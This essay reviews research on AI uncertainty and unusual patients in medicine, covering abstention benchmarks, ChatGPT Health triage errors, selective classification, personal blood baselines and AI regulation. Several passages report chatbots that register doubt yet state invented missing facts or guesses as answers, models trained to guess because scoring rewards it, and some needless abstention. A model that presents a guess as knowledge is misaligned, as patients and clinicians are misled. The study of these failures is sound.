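An estimate of uncertainty protects a patient only if it affects what the system tells people. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks a chatbot how much prednisone to give for a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A safe chatbot has to detect that the weight is missing, tell the owner, and avoid naming a dose. Researchers have found language models that fail at each of these steps, and the remedies differ. A model that doesn't detect the problem needs better information or training, while one that detects it but doesn't mention it may need only a different prompt.

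### What a model registers

Language models often produce signals that could be used to flag unreliable answers. In the rare-disease tests, one model got few answers right, but its confidence scores separated those from the wrong ones very well. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) finds that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, can internally detect that a problem has no solution but still don't decline to answer.

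In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) studied the probabilities that models such as GPT-4.1 gave to each option in medical exam questions. They used conformal prediction to turn these probabilities into sets of possible answers, designed to include the correct answer 90% of the time. A larger set means that the model is less certain. Accuracy was generally lower on questions with larger sets, so a hospital could use set size as a warning that the model's answer may be wrong.

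The signal was much weaker when a question lacked a crucial fact. When Machcha and colleagues had another model delete details that a doctor would need, the answer sets grew only slightly. They grew far more when the researchers added an option to abstain, but part of that increase may simply reflect the extra answer available to include in each set.

Neither the size of a set nor an out-of-distribution detector can reveal an outlier whose records look ordinary, such as the carriers in the dosing example.

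### What the reply admits

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama, on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some lacked a necessary detail, some rested on a false assumption, and some concerned things that nobody knows. A reply counted as abstaining even if it only expressed doubt. Models abstained on nearly all the questions in one collection of known unknowns, but on almost none of the unanswerable ones in a medical collection called MediQ. Model size made almost no difference. A Llama model with 405 billion parameters did about as well as one with 8 billion.

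Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average for two models compared with the ordinary versions they came from. Often the written reasoning expressed doubt, and the final answer then invented the missing fact. A carefully worded instruction raised abstention, although Kirichenko and colleagues don't think it cures the underlying weakness. (Another language model judged which replies counted as abstaining and was right about 88% of the time, so small differences mean little.)

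Newer models have shown the same reluctance on medical questions. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer in multiple-choice questions with an option to abstain, and tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and 15 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. On difficult cases from medical journals, with three wrong answers and one option to abstain, GPT-5.2 abstained about 50% of the time when that option was "None of the above", 25% when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance". Choosing at random would mean abstaining 25% of the time.

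Guo and colleagues suspect that models abstain less as the wording gives them less authority. The three phrases do mean different things. "None of the above" is correct once the right option has been removed, whereas "I don't know" would be false if the model had recognised the disease. But such a model would also reject the three remaining answers, and GPT-5.2 chose one of them about three times in four. When both phrases were available, it picked "I don't know" in fewer than 1% of cases.

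The paper also reports that a "humility deficit", the gap between a model's accuracy and its abstention rate, tends to grow with model size. The gap widens whenever a model becomes more accurate but abstains just as often, so a larger deficit doesn't necessarily mean a less cautious model. On the journal cases, GPT-5.2 abstained more often than the older GPT-4o (50% against 30%). It is more worrying for outliers that models abstained least on these cases, which probably describe the least typical patients in the study.

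Machcha and colleagues compared a model's abstentions with human judgement on a sample of questions with details deleted. Abstaining was the right choice for 78% of the questions, but the model abstained on only 13% of those. The percentages fit a sample of 49 questions, with the model abstaining on 5 of the 38 where it should have. With a sample that small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, which is still low.

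Asking a chatbot to rate its own confidence may not reveal when it is wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), 95.6% of 1,665 confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 replies that treated an emergency as something less urgent. If confidence were unrelated to accuracy, all 23 would be rated "high" about a third of the time ($0.956^{23} = 0.36$), so the ratings carried almost no information about accuracy.

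In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians and nine models graded answers to 3,800 questions and could abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven models abstained on about 0.5% of answers or less overall, and two of them, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, never abstained. The two models that abstained most, at 4.2% and 6.4%, were the smallest open models and agreed least with the physicians.

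The models were not necessarily overconfident. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians' majority almost as closely as individual physicians did, so abstaining may rarely have been warranted. Grading an answer is also easier than treating a patient, and the physicians could see a reference answer. Models released since these tests may behave differently.

### When abstaining is the mistake

A model that abstained whenever a fact was missing would do well on most of these tests but be of little use in a clinic, where some information is nearly always missing. *ClinDet-Bench* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether models can tell which missing facts matter, using 16 medical scoring systems. One of these is CHADS₂, which estimates stroke risk in people with atrial fibrillation. CHADS₂ gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood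 pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over. A total of two or more means high risk.

If a patient has had a stroke and nobody has measured her blood pressure, she is at high risk whatever the reading would be. If her only known risk factor is high blood pressure and nobody has tested her for diabetes, her total could be one or two, and the doctor needs the test. In general, with a threshold $T$ and a lowest and highest possible score of $S_{\min}$ and $S_{\max}$, the missing facts matter only when

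$$S_{\min} < T \le S_{\max}.$$

Watanabe and colleagues tested each model only on scoring systems it had explained correctly. The table shows the share of cases each model got right, first with an ordinary prompt and then with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and encouraged the model to choose "unable to determine" if unsure.

| Model | Enough information, ordinary prompt | Enough information, cautious prompt | Too little information, ordinary prompt | Too little information, cautious prompt |
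|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 85% | 11% | 57% |
| o3-pro | 97% | 97% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 86% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 43% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 93% | 93% | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 81% | 62% | 64% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89% | 89% | 32% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 72% | 62% | 69% |

Every model made premature judgements, and all but Gemini 3 Pro also abstained needlessly. Premature judgements were much more common. With the cautious prompt, all eight models made fewer of them, and only Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 abstained needlessly more often. These results don't support Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that reducing premature judgements inevitably causes more needless abstention. The trade-off they found comes largely from comparing different models with one another. Each percentage is based on about 20 to 32 cases, so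 the differences between models are uncertain.

In 82% of the errors with step-by-step reasoning, the model filled in a missing fact with a plausible value and then judged the case as if that value were known. This is especially risky for outliers. The guess will usually be right because most patients have the usual value, but an outlier's true value may be far from it.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a language model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The researchers trace such errors partly to the training text and partly to how developers grade finished models.

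In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles what it has read. Kalai and colleagues relate this to the easier task of judging whether a statement is true. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of true statements and random falsehoods, and the model counts a statement as true if it gives it a high enough probability. Then

$$\text{error rate when writing} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{error rate when judging} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta,$$

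where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of true and false statements that sound plausible, and $\delta$ is a calibration error that is usually small at this stage. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so the fraction is only about 0.003. If a model misjudges 10% of statements about birthdays, at least about 20% of the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts, so a model can only learn it from its training text. The share of birthdays that appear exactly once in that text helps estimate how many are missing, since a fact that appeared once could easily not have appeared at all. If 20% appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. By the same reasoning, the minimum error rate should be higher for rare diseases than for common ones, because some details of rare diseases appear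 in only one or two papers.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, more than admitting ignorance, so developers who aim for high scores end up training models to guess. If tests deducted three points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability $p$ of being right would earn $p - 3(1-p)$ points on average, and guessing would raise the expected score only when $p$ was above 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the established tests are scored instead of adding more tests for hallucination.

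Some of Kirichenko and colleagues' results fit this account. They tested a family of models saved at successive stages of training, and the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers made the models abstain less often.

The minimum error rate is less of a barrier than it sounds. It applies to a model after the first stage of training, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which made an earlier version of the argument, notes that later training can reduce hallucination, though it also makes models less well calibrated. The argument about facts that appear only once in the training data also assumes that those facts follow no pattern. The symptoms of a rare disease often follow from the gene or organ involved, so a model may be able to infer some that were missing from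 its training data. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis covers models that search for information, but a model that finds the right paper can use the facts in it without having memorised them.

Watanabe and colleagues instead attribute premature answers to a failure to reason through every possible value of a missing fact. The models they tested gave such answers even when they were allowed to abstain. The two explanations are compatible, because a model that learned to guess under the usual scoring could keep guessing after a prompt tells it to be careful.

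### A danger named and then discounted

An AI model can mention a danger in its reply and still give advice that ignores it. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health service, on 60 written cases. Each case had 16 versions, which varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had played down the symptoms, for a total of 960 replies. In each reply, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

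Among cases with a single correct level of urgency, the service was right in 93% of replies about patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% of replies about those who should do so within a day or two. It was right in only 35% of replies about patients who could stay at home and 48% of replies about emergencies. In the other 52% of emergency replies (33 of 64), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

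Those 64 replies came from four cases that covered only two conditions: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 replies about textbook emergencies such as stroke, the service missed none. The error rate across all 192 emergency replies was 17%.

The service's explanations suggest what went wrong. In an asthma case, it noted that a slightly raised carbon dioxide level was an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted this because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Another safeguard, a banner with a crisis line, failed in a similar way. It appeared in all 16 replies when a patient described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, but in none of the 16 when the same description came with normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide.

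The test covers extreme severity rather than unusual people. Asthma and diabetes are common, and medical texts describe their emergencies at length. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few clinical extremes, but the perfect result on textbook emergencies is evidence against a general tendency to judge cases as moderate. The test is relevant to outliers because it suggests that a system may recognise a warning sign and still give more weight to reassuring details.

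An OpenAI spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study doesn't reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT usually go and gives a misleading picture of real performance. A real user can answer follow-up questions, but conversation doesn't guarantee a better result. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes an experiment in which people discussed medical scenarios with chatbots. Participants identified the condition about a third of the time and chose the right next step 43% of the time, partly because they didn't know which symptoms to mention. OpenAI replied that this experiment used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since addressed some of the concerns.

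In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) repeated the triage test with six models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They varied the wording of the cases and the form of the answer. The table shows how often the models recommended something less urgent than the emergency department in the four emergency cases.

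| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Less urgent advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |
| As a patient might write it | One of four letters | 21% |

Every free-text reply scored as a miss advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, usually the same day. Many replies added conditional advice, such as going to the emergency department if a home test showed high blood sugar. The scoring recorded only the main recommendation, so sensible conditional advice could count as an error. A doctor judged 20 of 23 sampled free-text replies to be safe, and did not agree that the asthma cases clearly needed emergency care.

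The retest shows that 52% is a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general mishandle emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so the retest doesn't rule out a fault in that product. With the original wording and format of the asthma case with the raised carbon dioxide level, the six models they tested recommended the emergency department every time, while ChatGPT Health did so in 3 of 16 replies. That looks like a fault in ChatGPT Health, unless the reviewing doctor is right that the less urgent advice was acceptable.

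Newer models have had mixed results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, the advice was not urgent enough in 4 of 50 replies from ChatGPT-5.5, 8 of 50 from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 of 50 from Grok 4.1. OpenAI has also changed its service since the original test. *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the free default model performed about as well as OpenAI's frontier models on the company's own health evaluations. Those evaluations don't show whether the service would now pass the asthma cases.

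### Who gains when a system abstains

A system that abstains when its confidence is low can become even worse for a group it already serves badly. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested abstention on five datasets of images and text. Abstaining raised average accuracy, but it often widened the gaps between groups and sometimes lowered accuracy for a group.

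To see how, suppose each answer's score is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. Suppose also that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that the model answers only when its confidence is at least 1.

| Group | Average score | Accuracy if the system always answers | Accuracy if it abstains when unsure | Answer rate |
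|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| Harder cases | 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| Cases with a misleading clue | −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

When a model declines to answer cases it is unsure about, accuracy rises most for the majority. It also rises for the harder cases, but their gap with the majority widens from 24 to 27 percentage points. Accuracy falls for people whose cases contain a misleading clue, because the model is wrong about them more often when it is confident than when it is unsure. If these people make up 1% of patients and the majority make up the rest, overall accuracy still rises from about 84% to 95%.

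The X-ray model that learned to recognise chest drains may be quite confident that an untreated patient with a collapsed lung is healthy, because the drain it associates with the disease is missing. Withholding the model's least confident answers would not prevent such errors.

Jones and colleagues proved that for bell curves and similar distributions, abstaining raises a model's accuracy on a group if the model was already right about more than half the group, and lowers it if the model was right about fewer than half. They also trained models with group DRO, which requires a list of groups. This made the models' accuracy before abstaining more similar across groups, and abstaining then helped every group.

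How often the system answers also matters. In the example, it declines to answer for about half the majority but two thirds of the other groups. If a specialist sees those patients promptly, they may be better off than the people who got an automated answer. If nobody does, the system will have caused the most delay for the groups on which it performs worst.

### How doctors read a missing answer

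Developers who withhold unreliable predictions usually assume that doctors will decide as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who had to diagnose and treat hospital patients. The clinicians were right 66% of the time without AI, 56% when they saw inaccurate predictions, and 64% when they were told instead that the system had withheld those predictions.

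Withholding bad predictions prevented most of the harm to overall accuracy, but it changed the kind of mistakes clinicians made. Compared with clinicians who had no AI, those who learned that the system had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments. One likely explanation is that they took the missing prediction as a sign that the system had found nothing wrong.

A doctor who treats an abstention as a negative result can badly underestimate a patient's risk. Suppose 300 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. The system reports pneumonia in 220 patients, 200 of them correctly, and no pneumonia in 680, of whom 50 are ill. It abstains on the remaining 100, half of whom are ill. The doctor will act as if these 100 patients had a 7% chance of pneumonia, when the true figure is 50%. If the system is good at detecting when a patient is unlike its training data, many of the 100 will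 be outliers, and they will suffer most of the harm from the doctor's mistake.

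## Designs that serve unusual people better

A system that abstains at the right moment still leaves the patient without an answer. Several designs are meant to give unusual people better answers, but each addresses a different failure, and few have good evidence behind them.

### An athlete's own blood as the standard

Anti-doping authorities once held every athlete to the same fixed limits. For men, one limit was a haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) of 50%. *Athlete biological passport* (Dragčević, Pandžić Jakšić and Jakšić, 2024) cites research in which 10.4% of elite male rowers were naturally above 51%, compared with 3.9% of men who weren't athletes. The limits put clean rowers under suspicion, and athletes with naturally low values could dope without exceeding them.

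The Athlete Biological Passport, which the World Anti-Doping Agency introduced in 2009, uses a personal baseline, meaning a person's own earlier measurements. A new athlete starts with limits for the population, adjusted for traits such as sex, age and type of sport. Each blood sample then moves the limits toward the athlete's own usual values. Roshan, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of methods to generate adaptive reference ranges in longitudinal monitoring*, write out the calculation for this kind of model. Let $\mu$ be the population average, $\tau$ the standard deviation of people's usual levels, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of one person's readings around their own usual level. After $n$ readings with an average of $\bar y$, the estimate of the person's usual level, $m_n$, and its variance, $v_n$, are

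$$m_n = \frac{\mu/\tau^2 + n\bar y/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2}, \qquad v_n = \frac{1}{1/\tau^2 + n/\sigma^2}.$$

The next reading counts as unusual if it falls outside $m_n \pm 2.58\sqrt{v_n + \sigma^2}$, a range that should contain 99% of readings. The estimate $m_n$ is a weighted average of the person's own data and the population's, like those evaluators use for small groups, but the person's data soon outweigh the population's.

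Suppose men's usual haemoglobin averages 150 grams per litre, with $\tau = 10$ and $\sigma = 5$, and a rower's samples average 168.

| Samples so far | Estimated usual level | 99% range for the next sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 121–179 |
| 1 | 164 | 147–182 |
| 4 | 167 | 153–181 |
| 10 | 168 | 154–181 |

A reading of 150 is exactly average for men, but after four samples it would trigger an alarm for this rower. A reading that low could mean that he is ill, has lost blood, or has had blood withdrawn for a later transfusion. The old fixed limit for men was 175, which he would naturally exceed in about 8% of samples.

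*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* credits the passport with identifying more than 180 anti-doping rule violations, though that count excludes any dopers it missed. *The Influence of Training Load on Hematological Athlete Biological Passport Variables* reports that more than 30,000 blood samples are collected each year. Even if they all came from clean athletes, a 99% range would produce about 300 false alarms a year for each marker. Three experts therefore review each suspicious profile, along with information about illness, travel and altitude training.

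The review *Factors Confounding the Athlete Biological Passport* describes the method as "rather robust" to confounding factors. According to Dragčević and colleagues, it doesn't yet correct for the volume of plasma, the liquid part of blood. Endurance training increases plasma and dilutes the red cells, which can make a healthy athlete look anaemic. Widening the limits to allow for this would let more small doses of banned drugs go undetected.

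The same approach can help outside anti-doping. Roshan and colleagues followed a female runner whose level of hydroperoxides, a sign of physical stress, was nearly always above the range for the other women. Most of her 18 readings fell within her personal range, but the 16th dropped sharply and fell outside it. That was her only reading within the group range. The researchers don't report what caused the drop, so it may have been harmless.

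### When a personal baseline misleads

A personal baseline cannot help the first time a person is tested. In the haemoglobin example, a clean athlete whose usual level is 180 has about a 60% chance of an alarm on his first sample. One earlier reading of 180 would raise his upper limit to 191 and largely solve the problem, but a patient who arrives at an emergency department may have no earlier reading. Limits based entirely on a person's own data typically need at least five samples, according to research cited in *A Parametric Empirical Bayes Approach to Personalized Reference Intervals*.

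A long-standing illness can also become part of the baseline. Roshan and colleagues calculated a personal range for a patient with type 1 diabetes who wore a glucose sensor. Of the patient's 2,029 readings, 288 were above or below clinical limits, but 178 of those fell within the personal range. They were normal for this patient, but high glucose damages the body however long it has lasted. The same problem would arise if an athlete's heart wall was already thick from inherited disease at the first scan, or if an athlete was doping before the first sample for the passport.

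A doctor can guard against this by keeping fixed danger limits alongside the personal range. Another option is to compare the patient's history with what is usual in healthy people. *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (2026) does this with a model called NORMA. The study found that purely personal ranges flagged too many results as abnormal and predicted patients' health less well, and that adding population expectations resolved the problem. But those expectations may come from healthy people who are quite unlike an outlier patient.

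### Models that adapt and assistants that ask

The best evidence for adapting a model to one person comes from speech recognisers trained on a single speaker's voice. Speech recognition suits this approach because a user can supply many examples and correct the recogniser's mistakes. Few medical decisions offer that kind of feedback. For example, a patient may have a hundred blood counts over a lifetime but will have few, if any, heart attacks for a model to learn from.

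An assistant that doesn't know a person's history could ask about unusual traits before giving advice. In the earlier dosing example, 1% of people carry an unrecorded gene variant. Suppose the assistant asks patients whether they have ever reacted badly to a similar drug, and 80% of carriers and 5% of other people say yes. Among 10,000 patients, 80 carriers and 495 others would say yes. A "yes" therefore raises the chance that a patient is a carrier from 1% to 14%, which could justify a gene test. The other 20 carriers would say no and go undetected.

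Such questions may help, because chatbots often assume typical values for missing facts, and users often don't know which symptoms to mention. But the tests that revealed these problems did not measure whether asking about rare traits solves them. An assistant would also have to choose its questions well, because few people would answer a long list of questions about conditions they almost certainly don't have.

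In 2025, Azhir and colleagues proposed a more ambitious "N-of-1" system, in which many specialised AI agents would assess one patient. Each agent would focus on an organ system, a patient population or a type of analysis. A coordinating program would weigh their answers by reliability, uncertainty and the amount of relevant data. The doctor would receive a risk estimate with a range, links to the evidence, and a warning if the patient is unlike those in the training data. The system would give a high-confidence recommendation only if the agents agreed.

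This system has been proposed but not tested. Its weakest part is probably the agreement rule, because agents that learned from similar records will tend to fail on the same unusual people, as commercial systems already do. Their agreement would then give the doctor false confidence about the patients the system was designed for. An agent devoted to a very small population would also still have few cases to learn from.

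### Finding patients whom nobody suspected

Most tools for diagnosing rare diseases help only after someone suspects one. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches a whole hospital's records for patients who should have their genes sequenced. The paper cites research showing that sequencing leads to a diagnosis in 25 to 50% of suspected genetic cases, but most people who could benefit never see a geneticist.

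In RESCUE, a language model first sorts about 15,000 diagnosis and test codes by what they reveal about genetic disease. A conventional machine-learning model then compares patients who have had genetic testing or a genetic diagnosis with similar patients who haven't. It treats the second group as unlabelled instead of healthy, because some of them may have an undiagnosed disease. After this model scores every eligible patient, a language model reads up to ten notes about each top candidate and removes patients who have already had the relevant tests.

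Liu and colleagues ran RESCUE on records from Boston Children's Hospital up to the end of 2021 and checked what happened afterwards. The strictest shortlist contained 152 patients whom both the model and a separate set of rules had flagged, and 31 of them had already been tested. Among shortlisted patients with enough follow-up, 26.5% later had a genetic work-up, compared with 3.6% of a low-scoring group.

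Those later work-ups show that RESCUE often chose the same patients as the hospital's doctors, but its main purpose is to find patients whom doctors miss. So a genetic counsellor reviewed 15 shortlisted patients who had received no later work-up, without knowing which group each patient came from. Twelve needed testing and could have been offered it. Of the other three, two didn't meet the criteria and one already had a test on order. Twelve of 15 gives the reported precision of 80%, but with so few patients the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 93%.

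If the 80% figure held and sequencing led to a diagnosis for a quarter to a half of those who needed it, contacting 100 families would produce 20 to 40 diagnoses, a rate few screening programmes match. But the study used only past records, so it can't show how many families would accept testing or get a diagnosis.

The short list also misses nearly everyone it should find. Liu and colleagues checked RESCUE against 2,049 eligible patients from a separate rare-disease registry. Only 3.5% of them, or about 72 people, were flagged by both the model and the rules, even with a lower score threshold than the short list uses. The model and the rules seldom picked the same patients, so a hospital with more geneticists could find many more by using the model alone. But nobody reviewed the charts of that larger group for missed cases, so its false-alarm rate is unknown.

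RESCUE did not score about 268,000 of the hospital's 495,000 active patients, because it requires at least two visits in each of the previous two years. Many of them probably come from families who struggle to reach a specialist hospital. The model also learned from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, so it may overlook the same kinds of people that doctors do. Liu and colleagues have not yet tried it at another hospital.

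### A right to another kind of decision

Canada published a standard in December 2025 that deals directly with people outside the data norm. A committee chaired by Treviranus wrote Accessibility Standards Canada's *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). It defines "statistical discrimination" as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people far from the average, and notes that proportional data can't cure it. The standard is voluntary, but an organisation that adopts it must:

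- report a system's performance separately for disabled people, and choose accuracy measures that capture harm to outliers
- obtain informed consent before using AI to help make decisions about disabled people
- offer an alternative of similar speed, cost and convenience, such as a decision by a person with relevant expertise
- have staff who can recognise when someone is too unlike the data for an AI-assisted decision.

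An annex applies this to face-recognition data from 100,000 people, more than 90% of them without disabilities. A system built on the data could help flight attendants check passport photos if a person can step in without delay. It should not control entry to a building with no human oversight or other way in.

The right to an alternative has an advantage over the technical remedies because it doesn't require anyone to detect the outlier or collect more data. A blind student can refuse exam software that tracks eye movements without first proving that it makes mistakes about her. But people can use the right only if they know they are unusual, and the carriers in the dosing example don't. The right also covers only disabled people, so it wouldn't protect a healthy rower with a large heart. And the human alternative may be worse, as it would be for a speaker whose personal recogniser recognises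 his speech more accurately than his assistants do.

The standard sets no numerical thresholds, on the grounds that technical precision can't accommodate so much human variety. That makes compliance hard to check. For instance, it requires comparable accuracy for disabled people and others but sets no minimum for either. Guidance from the Inclusive Design Research Centre recommends that developers publish the lowest accuracy for any subgroup alongside the average.

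### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act is binding law, but its main duties on data and accuracy for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, don't apply yet. *Article 10*, in the European Commission's current text, requires developers to use data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative", as complete and free of errors as possible, and statistically suited to the people on whom the system is meant to be used. They must also look for harmful biases and gaps in the data. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, with accuracy figures stated in the system's instructions.

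These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026) and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason for the delay was that companies needed the technical standards first, and those were late.

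Even when the duties apply, they may do little for the rarest people, because they are just as rare in representative data as in the population. Article 10 sets no minimum number of cases for a small group. The duty to identify gaps could be more useful, because a developer who finds nobody over 95 in the data would at least have to consider what to do about it.

### More data on people who are easy to identify

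Finding out whether a system fails disabled people usually requires knowing who is disabled, but European law restricts the use of health data. Article 4a of the AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which added the article, justifies the exception as a substantial public interest. It extends an earlier exception for developers of high-risk systems to developers of other systems and organisations that use AI. This wider group may use the data to look for bias but is not required to.

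*Art. 4a AI Act*, on ai-act-law.eu, sets strict conditions for using the exception. The organisation must show that synthetic or anonymous data wouldn't work, limit who can see the records, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. These conditions protect privacy but make the exception hard to use for rare groups. If six hospitals each have five patients with the same disease, they can't pool their records under Article 4a to make a test group of 30. They would need another legal basis, such as the patients' consent.

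Duell-Piening, writing in Verfassungsblog, opposes the push to collect more disability data. She argues that there is little evidence that more data corrects bias, and that a trained model can sometimes reveal personal data, especially rare details. Collection can also be coercive, for example when people must disclose a disability to receive an essential service. Many people have good reasons to keep such information private, and she wants them to retain the right to do so.

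A rough calculation supports her concern about privacy. Foy, Petherbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Hematologic setpoints are a stable and patient-specific deep phenotype*, found that a typical healthy adult's usual values on nine blood counts distinguish them from 98% of other people. In a town of 50,000, someone who knew those values could narrow the search to about 1,000 people. If the record also showed a disability that affects one person in 1,000 and is unrelated to the blood counts, only about one person would fit. A disease that affects one person in 25,000 would narrow the search to about two people even without the blood counts. Deleting names therefore does little to protect outliers, and the personal baseline that helps a doctor interpret their results also helps a stranger identify them.

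The Canadian standard requires separate results for disabled people and anonymisation that makes re-identification impossible. These requirements can conflict for very small groups, because blurring a patient's age, diagnosis and location hides who they are but may also remove the details that explain why the system failed.

Duell-Piening's claim that more data has little proven benefit is too broad. Extra recordings greatly reduced errors for people with impaired speech, although extra examples of wheelchair users made matters worse for Treviranus's friend. Duell-Piening's objections are also much weaker for testing than for training. A few dozen volunteers can expose a serious failure, and a patient organisation could recruit and pay them, let them withdraw, and give the developer only the results. Training a model may require thousands of records, which usually come from people who were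 not asked for permission.

She also cites another researcher, Wald, who suggests that developers personalise systems instead of classifying people. A speech recogniser can learn its owner's voice on their phone without a diagnosis, and the recordings need not leave the device. This approach wouldn't work for rare diseases, because doctors can recognise a patient's condition only if earlier patients allowed someone to describe theirs.
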